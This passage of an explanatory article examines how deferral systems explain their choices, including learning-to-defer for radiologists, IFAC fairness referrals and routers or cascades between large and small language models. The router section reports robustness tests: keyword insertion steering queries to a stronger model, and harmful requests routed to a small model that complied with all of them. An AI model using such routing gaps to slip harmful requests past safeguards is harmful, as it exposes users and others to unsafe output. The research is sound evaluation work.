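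Alves and colleagues also limit how many cases each expert can take. Their program estimates each expert's chance of being right on each case, then assigns the whole batch to minimise the expected cost of errors. In tests on fraud alerts with simulated teams of nine analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 per cent on average.

Under such a limit, a case's route depends on the other cases in the batch. Suppose the radiologist has time for one more scan today. The radiologist would raise the chance of a correct answer by 0.07 on the scan in the table, and by 0.30 on a second scan, where the model has a 0.60 chance of being correct and the radiologist has a 0.90 chance. The radiologist therefore reads the second scan, and the first stays with the model. A search that edits only the first patient's scan can't find the most informative counterfactual for that patient, which is that the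 radiologist would have read their scan if the other patient's scan had not arrived.

### How a model learns the rule

Software has to estimate $p_m$ and $p_e$ from past cases. Madras and colleagues train a model with two outputs, a prediction and a probability of deferring. For each training case, the software defers with that probability and counts the error in the final decision, whether the model or the human made it. It then adjusts the model to reduce the total error. After training, the model defers when the probability of deferring is above 0.5.

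Mozannar and Sontag criticise this method because even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, it isn't guaranteed to arrive at the ideal rule. Their own method treats "defer" as one more label. A model that chooses between "pneumonia" and "healthy" gets a third output, and training pushes up the output for the correct label on every past case. If the expert was right about that case, training also pushes up "defer". They prove that, under ideal conditions, the outputs settle at

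$$\frac{\eta_i(x)}{1 + p_e(x)} \text{ for each label } i, \qquad \frac{p_e(x)}{1 + p_e(x)} \text{ for "defer"},$$

where $\eta_i(x)$ is the true probability of label $i$. In the example, if asking were free, the outputs would be 0.42 for pneumonia, 0.12 for healthy and 0.46 for "defer". The largest output wins, so the model defers, as the ideal rule requires.

Both methods learn about the expert from records of past decisions, but the person who receives the case may not have made those decisions. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling data from many decision-makers, because people tend to make similar mistakes. Alves and colleagues fit one model to a whole team, using records in which only one analyst reviewed each case, though the model takes account of which analyst it was. The 0.85 in the table is therefore a forecast. A hospital that tells a patient "the radiologist was more likely to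 be right" should be able to say whose past readings it relied on.

The model's own accuracy can depend on the expert too. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases, an expert who makes no mistakes on the larger group, and a simple model that can only separate the labels with a straight line. If the model is trained on its own, it has to fit both groups and will probably do badly on both. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and specialise in the smaller one. Alves and colleagues object that if the expert is unavailable, such a model will do badly on the cases it used to pass on.

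So the question "what if the radiologist had been less accurate?" has two possible answers. If the model stays the same, only $p_e$ changes, as in the third row of the table. If the hospital would have trained a different model to work with the weaker radiologist, that model might have read this scan better or worse. An explanation should make clear which case it describes.

### Deferring one feature at a time

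Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to build the explanation into the model. A concept bottleneck model first describes the input using a fixed list of features that people understand, called concepts, and then works out its answer from those concepts alone. Given a photograph of a bird, it might first detect whether the bill is cone-shaped and what colour the back is, and then name the species.

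In the deferring version, every concept has its own small network with "defer" as an extra output. If the network for bill shape defers, a person fills in the bill shape. The network that names the species then receives the completed list, and it can also defer. Pugnana and colleagues count 1 for each wrong answer, whether the model or a person gives it, and add $\lambda$ for each question a person answers. Training aims to minimise the total over all the concepts and the final answer, so $\lambda$ plays the role of $c$ in the ideal rule, and the model applies that rule separately to each question.

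The parts are trained independently, so mistakes about the species don't affect the concept networks. The proof that training aims at the right target depends on this independence. It also stops the concept outputs from carrying hidden information about the species, which would make them misleading as descriptions of the bird.

Pugnana and colleagues' main example is a photograph of a Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow, from a dataset with 112 concepts. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the model deferred five of the concepts to a human. The researchers note that blades of grass partly cover the bird's underparts, that its bill isn't clearly cone-shaped and that its back is barely visible. The model would have got some of the five concepts wrong on its own. The final stage named the right species with the human values, but the wrong one when the researchers reran it with the model's own values for those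 five concepts. It was even more confident with the true values of all 112 concepts, but a person would have had to supply them all.

This is more informative than a statement that the model was unsure, because a reviewer can see which parts of the bird the model deferred on. But the rerun is an outcome counterfactual. It shows that the human answers changed the predicted species, not why the model deferred on those parts. The grass and the hidden back are the researchers' reading of the photograph. The networks that decided to defer use a long list of numbers that another network computed from the picture, and nobody can read those numbers directly.

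Coverage, the share of cases that a model answers itself, depends heavily on $\lambda$. On the bird data, the model named almost no species itself when $\lambda$ was 0.05 or less. Coverage was 75 per cent at 0.1 and 89 per cent at 0.5, so at least one bird in eight went to a person at 0.1 but stayed with the model at 0.5. A list of unclear concepts wouldn't show that these deferrals depended on $\lambda$. On a synthetic dataset, coverage rose from 30 to 83 per cent as $\lambda$ went from 0.05 to 0.15, and from 6 to 55 per cent for an ordinary network that could defer only its final answer.

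On another dataset, of everyday objects and animals, the concepts don't contain enough information to tell a deer from a cat. When deferring to a human carried no penalty, the full model was right 98 per cent of the time and answered 82 per cent of cases itself. A version that could defer concepts but not the final answer was right only 91 per cent of the time. The full model defers here because the list of concepts is incomplete. No question about an individual concept would have settled the answer, so a reviewer who looked only for unclear concepts would miss the reason for deferring.

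Pugnana and colleagues write that their models "can explain the reasons for deferring on the final task". Their evidence is the sparrow and four other photographs. In the sparrow's case, the model went on to name the species itself, so that example is mainly about deferring concepts. In two of the other four, the simulated human got some concepts wrong because the relevant part of the bird wasn't visible. Pugnana and colleagues argue that the model was right to defer the species there, since help with the concepts would not have been enough. These examples show what such an explanation could look like, but not how often it would be correct.

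The sparrow may also be unusual. Across all the bird data, the full model named species no more accurately than a version that couldn't defer concepts, which Pugnana and colleagues attribute to human mistakes about the concepts. Help with five concepts corrected the answer for this sparrow, but such corrections were evidently too rare, or too often offset by human errors, to raise overall accuracy.

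A stronger test is possible because the final stage takes only the concepts as input. An auditor could change one concept at a time, rerun the final stage and record whether it still defers. With 112 yes-or-no concepts, this takes 112 runs per bird and would produce a list of exact, readable counterfactuals for the deferral. Testing the concept stage is harder because someone would have to produce a picture of the same sparrow without the grass.

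### Rules that a reviewer can check

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* presents a simpler way to make referrals understandable. Its program, IFAC, sends a case to a person when the model is uncertain or its prediction looks discriminatory. It detects discrimination with explicit rules.

In one example, the model predicts with a probability of 74 per cent that a woman in her sixties who works in sales has a low income. IFAC first checks the prediction against rules it learned from separate data. One of them applies to her: the model predicted a low income for 90 per cent of women aged 60 to 69 in sales, but for only 40 per cent of other people of that age in sales. IFAC then finds the most similar people in the training data. Two-thirds of the similar white men had a high income, and none of the similar people from other groups did. Because this gap is large enough,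 IFAC treats the prediction as unfair and sends the case to a reviewer with the rule and the comparison cases.

The comparison cases are contrastive pairs from the records, and a reviewer can judge whether they are close enough. In another example, IFAC refers two black women in their thirties who work in management because of the same rule. The white men it compares with the first woman mostly have more education and work longer hours, so the reviewer might accept the prediction of a low income. The men it compares with the second woman match her in education and hours, so the reviewer has good grounds to overrule the model.

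Unlike the explanation for the sparrow, IFAC's gives the rule and the comparison that actually triggered the referral, so nobody has to infer the reason afterwards. But it is incomplete, because the referral also depended on the model's certainty. If a prediction looks unfair and the certainty is below a second threshold, IFAC reverses the prediction automatically. Had the model been less certain about the woman in sales, IFAC might have classed her as a high earner without anyone seeing her case. The thresholds come from a referral quota that the user sets, so a fuller explanation would include the quota.

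The researchers compared IFAC with a model that decides every case and with one that declines only when uncertain. The second of these and IFAC were both set to decline about 20 per cent of cases. The last two columns give the share of high earners whom the model wrongly classed as low earners:

| Method | Accuracy | White men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides every case | 78% | 33% | 60% |
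| Declines when uncertain | 83% | 26% | 67% |
| IFAC | 80% | 37% | 49% |

Declining only when uncertain gave the highest accuracy, but it made this error rarer for white men and more common for black women. IFAC reduced the error for black women, but it lost some accuracy and led to slightly more errors for white men than if the model had decided every case. Its effect was weaker on data about reoffending. The researchers did not test whether reviewers make fairer decisions with these explanations, and leave that to future work.

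IFAC doesn't take the reviewer's own bias into account. Madras and colleagues argue that if a doctor is biased against a group, a less biased model should defer fewer of that group's cases. IFAC would refer a member of the group to the doctor whenever the model's prediction looked unfair, even if the doctor would be worse. IFAC could therefore refer a patient whose case the model would keep under learning to defer. The honest explanation for keeping it might be "the model kept your case because our doctors do badly with patients like you", which few hospitals would want to tell a patient.

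### Was the human more likely to be right?

In learning to defer, the basic reason for every referral is that the expert was likely enough to do better than the model. Outcome counterfactuals can test whether this is true. As before, $T(1)$ and $T(0)$ record whether the expert and the model, respectively, would get a case right, and $T(1) - T(0)$ is the effect of deferring it.

An owner who also runs the model on the deferred cases can average this effect over all of them, as Palomba and colleagues do. Researchers more often report how much deferral improves the accuracy of the whole system, which is a much smaller number when the system defers few cases:

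$$\text{gain in overall accuracy} = \text{share of cases deferred} \times \text{average effect on deferred cases}.$$

Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral methods on one synthetic and four real datasets. On the hate speech dataset, when the system deferred about a tenth of the posts, a person was almost 30 percentage points more likely than the model to label a deferred post correctly (an average effect of 0.295). Overall accuracy rose by only about 3 points. When the system deferred every post, the average effect was 0.019. A human reader improved accuracy little on most posts, and the system had picked out the ones where a human helped a lot.

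Galaxy photographs gave a different result. When the system deferred more than about 30 per cent of them, people did worse on average than the model on the photographs they received. When it deferred 10 or 20 per cent, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. Saying that a picture went to a person because people do better on such pictures would have been a poor explanation, even if it accurately described what the designers had intended.

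The average can also hide differences between groups. On chest X-rays, with 20 per cent of scans deferred, the effect was 0.21 overall and 0.26 for men. For women it was smaller and not significantly different from zero. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral benefits male patients but not female ones. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because an effect that isn't statistically significant may still be real. A direct test of the difference between men and women would be more convincing. Still, a hospital has good reason to check whether deferral makes diagnosis more reliable for women before telling them that it does.

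If the model's answers on deferred cases are missing, the owner can still use regression discontinuity, which compares cases just on either side of the threshold. Suppose the model is right on 82 per cent of 200 scans just below the threshold, and radiologists are right on 88 per cent of 200 scans just above it. The estimated effect of deferring at the threshold is 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so the hospital can't rule out that deferring makes no difference there.

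Small samples of this kind are one reason why most of the estimates on real data in Palomba and colleagues' study were not significant. On the synthetic data, the method worked as it should:

| Share of cases deferred | Estimated effect at the threshold | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.36 | the model is better at the threshold, so defer fewer |
| 50 to 60% | not significant | the threshold is about right |
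| 40% | +0.49 | the human is better at the threshold, so defer more |

The system's overall accuracy was highest in the middle range, as the estimates suggested. Palomba and colleagues point out that the method assumes smooth change around the threshold, which data can disprove but can't prove.

A hospital could learn about cases further from the threshold by adding some randomness to which cases the model defers. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* examines how well a model would have done if it had not been allowed to decline any cases. This is impossible to know if the model always declines the same cases, because it could be arbitrarily bad at them. If it declines partly at random, it will answer some similar cases, and those answers can be used to estimate how it would have done on the cases it declined. Similarly, a hospital could send a radiologist a random 5 per cent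 of the scans that the model would normally keep, and check how well the radiologist reads them. Palomba and colleagues consider random deferral impractical, but having a radiologist read a few extra scans seems easier to justify than letting the model handle a patient who needs a radiologist.

### When deferral changes the human

The ideal rule assumes that an expert's accuracy on a case doesn't depend on what else the expert has to read that day. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) gives evidence that it does, and that a bias in which cases the model passes on can bias how people judge them.

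Models tend to be less sure about rare categories, so they defer cases in those categories more often. Only about 3 per cent of the chest X-rays used to train a detector of collapsed lungs belonged to the rarer category. When set to defer about a tenth of all scans, three deferral methods deferred between 38 and 48 per cent of the scans in that category. The researchers also made one type of galaxy rare in a training set by removing examples of it. That type's share of the deferred pictures rose from about half to about 90 per cent with two of the methods, and from 46 to 67 per cent with the third.

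They then asked 226 people to sort 150 galaxy photographs into "smooth" and "non-smooth". One group saw equal numbers of each, one saw 90 per cent smooth galaxies and one saw 90 per cent non-smooth. All the smooth photographs came from the same pool. People classified 72 per cent of them correctly in the balanced group, but only 62 per cent in the mostly smooth group. Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies was likewise lower in the group that saw mostly those.

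This is the reverse of what happens in airport screening, where people tend to miss rare items. The researchers suggest that the participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the two unbalanced groups, people who changed their answer after a long run were more likely to be wrong than those who changed after a short one. This analysis was exploratory. The participants were online volunteers who received no feedback, so radiologists may behave differently. The researchers propose telling experts that the mix may be uneven, but they did not test whether this helps.

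Even a much smaller drop would matter for the scan in the first table. The radiologist's 0.85 may have been measured on an ordinary mix of scans. If a queue full of similar scans lowers it to 0.82, deferring is worth 0.77 and the model should have kept the scan. The hospital's explanation would then quote a figure that was accurate when measured but that the deferrals themselves had made inaccurate.

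The causal estimates have the same problem. Palomba and colleagues assume, as medical trials usually do, that deferring one case doesn't affect the outcome of another. If the assumption fails, $T(1)$ for a scan depends on what else is in the radiologist's queue. If a hospital measures a benefit at one threshold and then defers twice as many scans, it will also change the mix of scans its radiologists read, and they may become better or worse at the ones they were already reading.

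## Explaining why a query went to a larger model

The people sorting galaxies seemed to start doubting themselves after a long run of similar questions, but a larger language model doesn't have this problem. A chat service can also easily estimate the outcome counterfactual that a hospital struggles with, by running both models on the same query and comparing the answers. Explaining why a particular query went to the larger model is harder, because the choice often comes from a small network that nobody can interpret, and the obvious explanation, that the query was hard, can be false.

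Some routers work by predicting outcome counterfactuals. *LatentRouter* (Cheng and Dong, 2026) trains a router for questions about images. The router predicts how well each available model would answer the same question, subtracts a penalty for cost, and picks the model with the highest result. If a company published these predictions, a user could learn, for example, that the router scored the small model 0.6 and the large one 0.8. The user still wouldn't know what in the image or the question led to those scores, because the router represents both as learned lists of numbers.

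### What a router estimates

Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, describe a router that many later studies use as a baseline. For each query $q$, it estimates the probability that the strong model's answer would beat the weak model's, and it chooses the strong model if

$$P(\text{strong wins} \mid q) \ge \alpha.$$

The company sets $\alpha$. A higher value sends fewer queries to the strong model and saves money.

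Suppose a user asks for "a toast for my sister, who teaches calculus". The router estimates a probability of 0.62, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the strong model writes the toast. If the estimate falls to 0.31 without the words "who teaches calculus", one counterfactual explanation is that the weak model would have answered if the user had left those words out. Another is that the weak model would have answered the original query if the company had set $\alpha$ at 0.7. The user can reword the query, but only the company can change $\alpha$.

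The estimate comes from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. No single pair of models had enough votes to train the router, so Ong and colleagues sorted the models into ten tiers by their scores on the site, and treated the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak. To get more data, they also had GPT-4 judge answers to about 120,000 other queries.

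The router has learned when people, or GPT-4, tend to prefer answers from one class of models over those from another. The company may be using a different pair of models from the one the router was trained on. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) notes that these routers can work with new pairs without retraining, but less well when the new pair's strengths differ from the old pair's. If the company replaced its large model with a worse one and kept the router, the same queries would still go to the large model. The explanation "The larger model was more likely to give you a better answer" could then accurately describe the router's estimate but be false of the two models in use.

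### What a cascade adds

A cascade has more information to use, because the small model has already answered. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) reported in *FrugalGPT* that a cascade could match the best single model, such as GPT-4, at up to 98 per cent lower cost. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* describes how such a system can judge an answer. A small network scores the answer's reliability based on the query, the answer and which model wrote it, and the cascade compares that score with a threshold.

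The natural counterfactual for a cascade is that the query would have stayed with the small model if that model's answer had been more certain. But nobody can edit that certainty directly. It could have been higher if the user had asked something different, or if the small model had happened to give a different answer to the same query.

Chance can matter a lot. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, test a measure of certainty called semantic entropy. The small model answers the query $k$ times, the software groups answers with the same meaning, and the uncertainty is

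$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. $H$ is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they are all different. Suppose a cascade draws ten answers and calls the larger model when $H$ is above 0.2. If six answers are "42" and four are "48", $H$ is 0.29 and the larger model takes over. With a split of nine to one, $H$ would have been 0.14 and the small model would have kept the query.

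Suppose the small model answers "42" 80 per cent of the time and "48" otherwise. At least nine of the ten answers will then agree in about 38 per cent of runs, so a user could send the same query twice and get a different model each time. The explanation "the small model's answers disagreed" would be accurate whenever the larger model took over, but it would reflect the particular ten answers sampled as much as the query.

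The decision to defer also shouldn't depend on certainty alone. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that the ideal rule for deferring to a radiologist, which weighs the model's and the radiologist's chances of being right and the cost of asking, also applies to deferring to a second model. As with a radiologist, a threshold on certainty alone works just as well if the second model is equally accurate on every query. The threshold can fail if the second model is a specialist, because the cascade may send poems to a model that is only good at code. It also wastes money on questions with unreliable or random labels, where the first model is unsure and the second can do no better.

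A small model's certainty may not indicate whether its answer is right. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), the average uncertainty per token, or fragment of text, was close to zero for right and wrong answers alike, so no threshold could separate them. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), small models graded student work and stated their confidence. A cascade of Claude models cut costs by 76 per cent compared with always using the large one. With Gemini models, the small model's confidence was a poor indicator of whether its grade was right, and the cascade agreed with the reference grades significantly less than the large model did alone. The explanation "A more certain answer would have stayed with the small model" was true of both cascades, but for Gemini it gave little reason to think that the switch was worthwhile.

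Price enters a cascade through the threshold, and sometimes through the measure of certainty itself. Pishehvar and colleagues point out that a cascade based on semantic entropy pays for $k$ small-model answers to every query, including those it keeps. If the larger model costs $\gamma$ times as much per answer and the cascade passes on a share $r$ of queries, it saves money only if

$$k + r\gamma < \gamma, \quad \text{or} \quad \gamma > \frac{k}{1-r}.$$

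If the smaller model generates ten answers per query and 30 per cent of queries are passed on, deferral saves money only when the larger model costs more than 14.3 times as much per answer. If it costs 12 times as much, sending every query to the larger model is cheaper, and there is no deferral decision to explain.

### The keyword test

Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, asked whether routers respond to a query's difficulty or only to its subject. They collected queries that a weak model should answer as well as a strong one: single-operation sums, short programs such as one that sorts a list, easy LeetCode problems, and translation requests. They then measured how many of these the routers sent to the strong model.

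They tested three of the RouteLLM routers, which estimate the strong model's chance of winning in different ways. One, called matrix factorisation, learns a score for how well each model suits a query. The other two are language models, a small one called BERT and a larger one based on Llama 3. All three chose between GPT-4o and a much smaller model. Kassem and colleagues also tested two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock, one for a pair of Meta's models and one for a pair of Anthropic's. The table shows the percentage of each kind of query that went to the stronger model:

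| Router | Simple code | Easy LeetCode | Simple maths | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| BERT | 100 | 100 | 98 | 94 |
| Llama-based | 92 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Amazon, Meta models | 32 | 24 | 70 | 65 |
| Amazon, Anthropic models | 30 | 7 | 64 | 80 |
| Random choice | 57 | 51 | 50 | 49 |

The open routers sent almost every query to GPT-4o, including single-operation sums. Some of the LeetCode problems may have been too hard for the weak models, but that can't explain why the routers sent the sums to GPT-4o. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the commercial routers have the same limitations. That seems fair for mathematics and translation but not for code, where both Amazon routers kept most of the simple queries with the smaller model. The pairs of models also differ, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

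For the keyword test, Kassem and colleagues took queries about writing, role-play and science that had gone to the weaker model and added words related to mathematics or coding. On average, 98 per cent then went to the stronger model. They don't report which words they added, how many queries they used or the results of any control edit. The keywords very probably mattered, because a control edit would have had to redirect most of the queries to explain a rate this high. They did not run the test on the Amazon routers, so the figure shouldn't be applied to those routers.

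In the toast example, the phrase "who teaches calculus" could therefore be the whole reason for the switch. If it were, a company that told the user "your request needed our more capable model" would be giving a false explanation. Saying that the request contained a word about mathematics would be embarrassing for the company, but it would be true and informative.

The effect of the subject also depends on the threshold. When Kassem and colleagues varied the threshold between 0.6 and 0.8, the share of mathematics questions from MT-Bench, a standard test, sent to GPT-4o fell from 100 per cent to zero. A full explanation of a switch between models therefore needs to include both the subject and the threshold.

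For harmful requests, the routers made the opposite mistake, sending queries to the small model that should have gone to the larger one. The matrix factorisation router sent only 4 per cent of them to GPT-4o and the rest to Mistral-7B, which complied with every harmful request in the test. GPT-4o complied with none when the requests were in plain text. Kassem and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, since nearly all the harmful queries sent to the small model closely resembled examples the router had learned from.

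### When a harder query would have stayed

Even a router that measured difficulty perfectly should not always send the hardest queries to the larger model. Pishehvar and colleagues distinguish three kinds of query. Both models answer easy queries correctly, so the larger one adds nothing. On queries of medium difficulty, only the larger model succeeds. Both models fail on very hard queries, so paying for the larger one is a waste.

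They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the number of steps in the model solution to measure difficulty. The step count scored 0.522 at picking out the problems that the small model got wrong and the larger one got right, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A second version of the measure, which could have detected a peak at medium difficulty, scored 0.499. The first score may therefore be low because counting steps is a poor measure of difficulty, not because the benefit peaks in the middle. Either way, a user told "we switched models because your problem had many steps" would have learned almost nothing about whether the switch could help.

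The argument for a peak doesn't depend on that experiment. It follows from the formula in a router built to be explained. Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *IRT-Router*, borrow item response theory, which examiners use to estimate how able students are and how difficult questions are. Their simpler version predicts that a model will answer correctly with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \cdot \theta - b)}},$$

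where $\theta$ lists the model's abilities, $a$ measures how much each ability matters for the query, and $b$ is the query's difficulty. The router then weighs this probability against the model's price.

Suppose $a \cdot \theta$ is 0 for a small model and 2 for a large one, and the large model's extra cost is worth 10 percentage points of accuracy:

| Difficulty $b$ | Small model correct | Large model correct | Gain | Model chosen |
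|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.6 points | small |
| 1 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 46.2 points | large |
| 6 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 1.6 points | small |

A user whose query had a difficulty of 1 could correctly be told that the small model would have answered an easier query, and also that it would have answered a much harder one. Difficulty explains the switch to the larger model only together with the two models' abilities and the price.

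In Song and colleagues' own tests, which used 20 models and weighted performance heavily, difficulty seemed to affect routing as expected. The router sent 80 per cent of the hardest 30 per cent of queries to DeepSeek-Chat. It sent 99 per cent of the easiest 30 per cent to a slightly weaker and cheaper Qwen model. The router was more accurate than GPT-4o alone, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

The explanations have less support than the routing. To show that $b$ measures difficulty, Song and colleagues point out that it ranks two mathematics problems in the same order as their official difficulty levels. The router also picked the single best model for a query only 2.7 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 5 per cent expected from a random choice among 20. They attribute this partly to several models having almost the same accuracy and price. This is a reasonable defence of the router,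 but it means that the query itself may not explain why the router chose DeepSeek-Chat rather than DeepSeek-Coder.

### Routing on named concepts

*Routesplain* (Štorek, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) restricts the router to reasons that people can read. Like the bird classifier that could defer individual concepts, it has two separately trained stages. The first network estimates a software query's concepts: the task, the programming language, the human language, the subject area, the code libraries needed and the complexity. The second chooses a model using only those concepts. Anyone can edit a concept and rerun the choice.

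The researchers used 38,685 examples from eight tasks, such as writing and repairing code, and recorded which of 16 models solved each one. The models had different strengths. Llama models did very well on PHP, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did well on Rust and Swift. A good router might therefore choose a model because the query is about Rust, whatever its difficulty. The larger model in a family isn't always the better choice either, since Grok 3 mini beat the full-sized Grok 3 on Java by 52 percentage points.

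Limiting Routesplain to concepts reduced its accuracy only a little. It outperformed every individual model and two opaque routers. The strongest opaque router was significantly more accurate than Routesplain at three of the cost settings tested, significantly less accurate at one, and about equal at the rest. At one setting, Routesplain was 8.5 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4.1 and cost 39 per cent less.

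Štorek and colleagues tested whether concepts control the choice by changing the programming language and keeping everything else the same. The probability of choosing one of the three best models for the new language rose by 37 percentage points on average. This is good evidence about the second network, but the test used generated lists of concepts instead of actual queries, with 1,000 lists for each of five pairs of languages and complexity set at random. If a user rewrote a PHP question as a Rust question, the first network might miss the change or also alter its estimate of complexity. The test therefore supports the claim that the router would have chosen another model if it had classified your query as Rust, but showing what would have happened if you had asked about Rust requires a test on rewritten queries.

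*LLMRank* (Agrawal and Gupta, 2025) also describes each query by readable features, including its difficulty, the kind of reasoning it needs and the expected form of the answer. But its network combines these with a text embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the query's wording, so the router could choose a model because of something in the embedding that the readable features don't capture. With no penalty for cost, LLMRank's answers were better than GPT-4's on average, at about a third of the cost. As evidence that its decisions are interpretable, Agrawal and Gupta give one example, a biology question with a complexity of 0.40 and two reasoning steps. The router sent it to a model called Mixtral, supposedly because the question required knowledge of biology. They don't show that the router would have chosen differently if any of those features had changed.

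### What "complexity" explains

Complexity is the most important concept in Routesplain at a high cost setting, where removing it lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, more than removing any other group of concepts. When Štorek and colleagues replaced the estimated complexity with the correct value, accuracy rose by up to 4.05 points, from 62.3 to 66.3 per cent. Correct values for the other concepts made almost no difference. They conclude that estimating complexity is the main bottleneck.

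But they define a query's complexity as the share of models that failed on it, calculated for all 16 models, for the reasoning models alone and for the non-reasoning models alone. The "correct" complexity therefore contains part of the answer the router is trying to find. If it shows that every non-reasoning model failed and every reasoning model succeeded, any reasoning model is a safe choice. The gain of 4.05 points comes from seeing some of the results in advance, and a network that reads only the query may never achieve it.

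The definition causes a similar problem for explanations. "We used a stronger model because your query was complex" means "because we predicted that many models would fail on it", which doesn't tell the user what about the query made failure likely. Štorek and colleagues also tried standard measures of complexity for code-writing tasks, such as the number of lines and branches, but these did not improve the routing. They suggest that the difficulty comes from combining calls to complicated libraries. If so, saying that would explain the choice better than "complexity" does.

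A reasonable defence is that examiners also define a difficult question as one that many students get wrong, and such a rating is useful because it predicts how other students will do. Routesplain also estimates complexity from the text before any model answers, so the estimate is a real cause of its choice. Such a rating would be more than a record of which models failed if it predicted failures by models that played no part in defining it. Song and colleagues, whose measure of difficulty also comes from records of which models succeeded, ran a similar test with a model their router had never seen. The router scored 0.62 at predicting which answers would be good, where 0.5 is guessing. This is weak support, and the score reflects the router's estimate of the new model's abilities as well as its estimate of difficulty.

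One could explain the choice by starting with the router's complexity estimate and searching for an edit to the request that lowers it. If removing one library from a coding request lowered the estimate enough to change which model was chosen, the user would learn which part of the request mattered. From the estimate alone, the user would learn little more than that the router expected the request to be difficult.

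### Routing on text patterns

*Routing Without Embeddings* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite problem, because its reasons are clear but may not mean much. Its router describes a query using 128 regular expressions, which are search patterns such as "any digit". For "Add 17 and 8.", a pattern that counts digits gives 3. A set of decision trees uses the results to predict how well each available model would answer. A language model wrote the patterns to imitate features found inside another language model, and was told to use punctuation, digits, capital letters and layout instead of topical words.

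Across four benchmarks, this router reached 76.43 per cent accuracy, compared with 76.41 per cent for the best router based on a neural text encoder and 73.50 per cent for always using the best single model. Thirty-two patterns were enough for 76.06 per cent. Making the encoder over a hundred times larger also brought little improvement. Much of what these routers learn seems to be visible on the surface of the text, at least on these benchmarks.

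The patterns also revealed which dataset a query came from. Questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test, had many short lines and numbers, while NarrativeQA questions, which are about stories, had more ordinary prose. So a router can do well by recognising the style of a test and learning which models do well on it. Real users don't write in the style of benchmarks, so a pattern that predicts success on a benchmark may not do so in a chat. But Lu and colleagues found that average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when queries were misspelled, paraphrased or otherwise reworded, so the router doesn't depend on exact phrasing.

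Software can easily check counterfactuals for such a router by deleting a digit or a bracket, recounting the patterns and seeing whether the router picks a different model. But the explanation "the small model would have answered if your message had contained two fewer digits" would puzzle most users. It would be more useful to a developer, who could see that the router was reacting to digits in a postcode.

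### What developers and users hear about a switch

*Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows* (Okamoto, Erol and Riedl, 2026) describes Topaz, a system that explains its choice of model to developers whose software splits a job among several models. Topaz uses public benchmarks to score each model on eight skills and estimates which skills each task needs. It chooses a model by weighing how well its skills fit the task against its price. It logs the scores and settings, and a language model turns the log into a short written explanation.

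They demonstrate it on a customer-support job with six tasks, at three settings of how much the developer cares about cost. Four of the tasks show the pattern:

| Task | Cost ignored | Middle setting | Cost matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical diagnosis | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Knowledge-base search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Mistral Small 3.1 |
| Refund calculation | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Mistral Small 3.1 |
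| Ticket classification | Gemini 3 Pro | Mistral Small 3.1 | Mistral Small 3.1 |

Each row gives exact counterfactuals about price. The tasks are the same throughout, so only the setting can account for a change of model.

An example from Okamoto and colleagues casts doubt on their argument that Topaz's written explanations reflect the system's actual logic because they come from the real scores. When cost is ignored, Topaz selects Claude for technical diagnosis, and the explanation attributes this to Claude's "superior logical reasoning and tool-use capabilities". But Topaz scores Claude at 0.966 for logical reasoning and Gemini at 0.988, and Claude scores higher than Gemini on only one of the eight skills, tool use. Claude does beat Mistral at logical reasoning, but a developer wondering why Topaz didn't choose Gemini would get a false reason.

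According to the explanation at the middle setting, Gemini matched the critical skills best and was also better value. But Claude had been chosen for this task when only the match counted. If the task's requirements hadn't changed, Claude still had the better match, by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Gemini was chosen for its price. "Claude would have done the diagnosis if you had ignored cost" would have been shorter and correct. Software could produce that sentence by rerunning the formula, without a language model to interpret the log.

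Ordinary users tend to get a general description instead. When OpenAI added a router to ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that the choice of model depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and the user's explicit intent, such as the words "think hard about this". A user can test the effect of explicit intent by adding that phrase and seeing whether the model changes. Users can't tell from the list which factor determined the model for a particular message, what counts as complex, or how the choice would change if computing were cheaper.

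## Asking a language model for its own counterfactual

A ChatGPT user who wonders why a larger model answered can ask it in the chat. However, a router selected that model before the model received the query, using an estimate and a threshold that normally aren't in the model's prompt. The model can therefore only guess at the reason, even if its reply sounds well informed. Testing the guess requires running the router on an edited query, because rerunning the model wouldn't show whether the router would have chosen differently. If the company copies the router's log into the prompt, the model can give the reason, but only by repeating the log.

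*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes that the working model decide to hand over a task partway through, instead of leaving that decision to a router or cascade. The user can then ask the model that made the decision what would have changed it. Researchers have tested whether such answers can be trusted, but mainly for ordinary decisions rather than decisions to hand over a task.

### Decide, explain, run again

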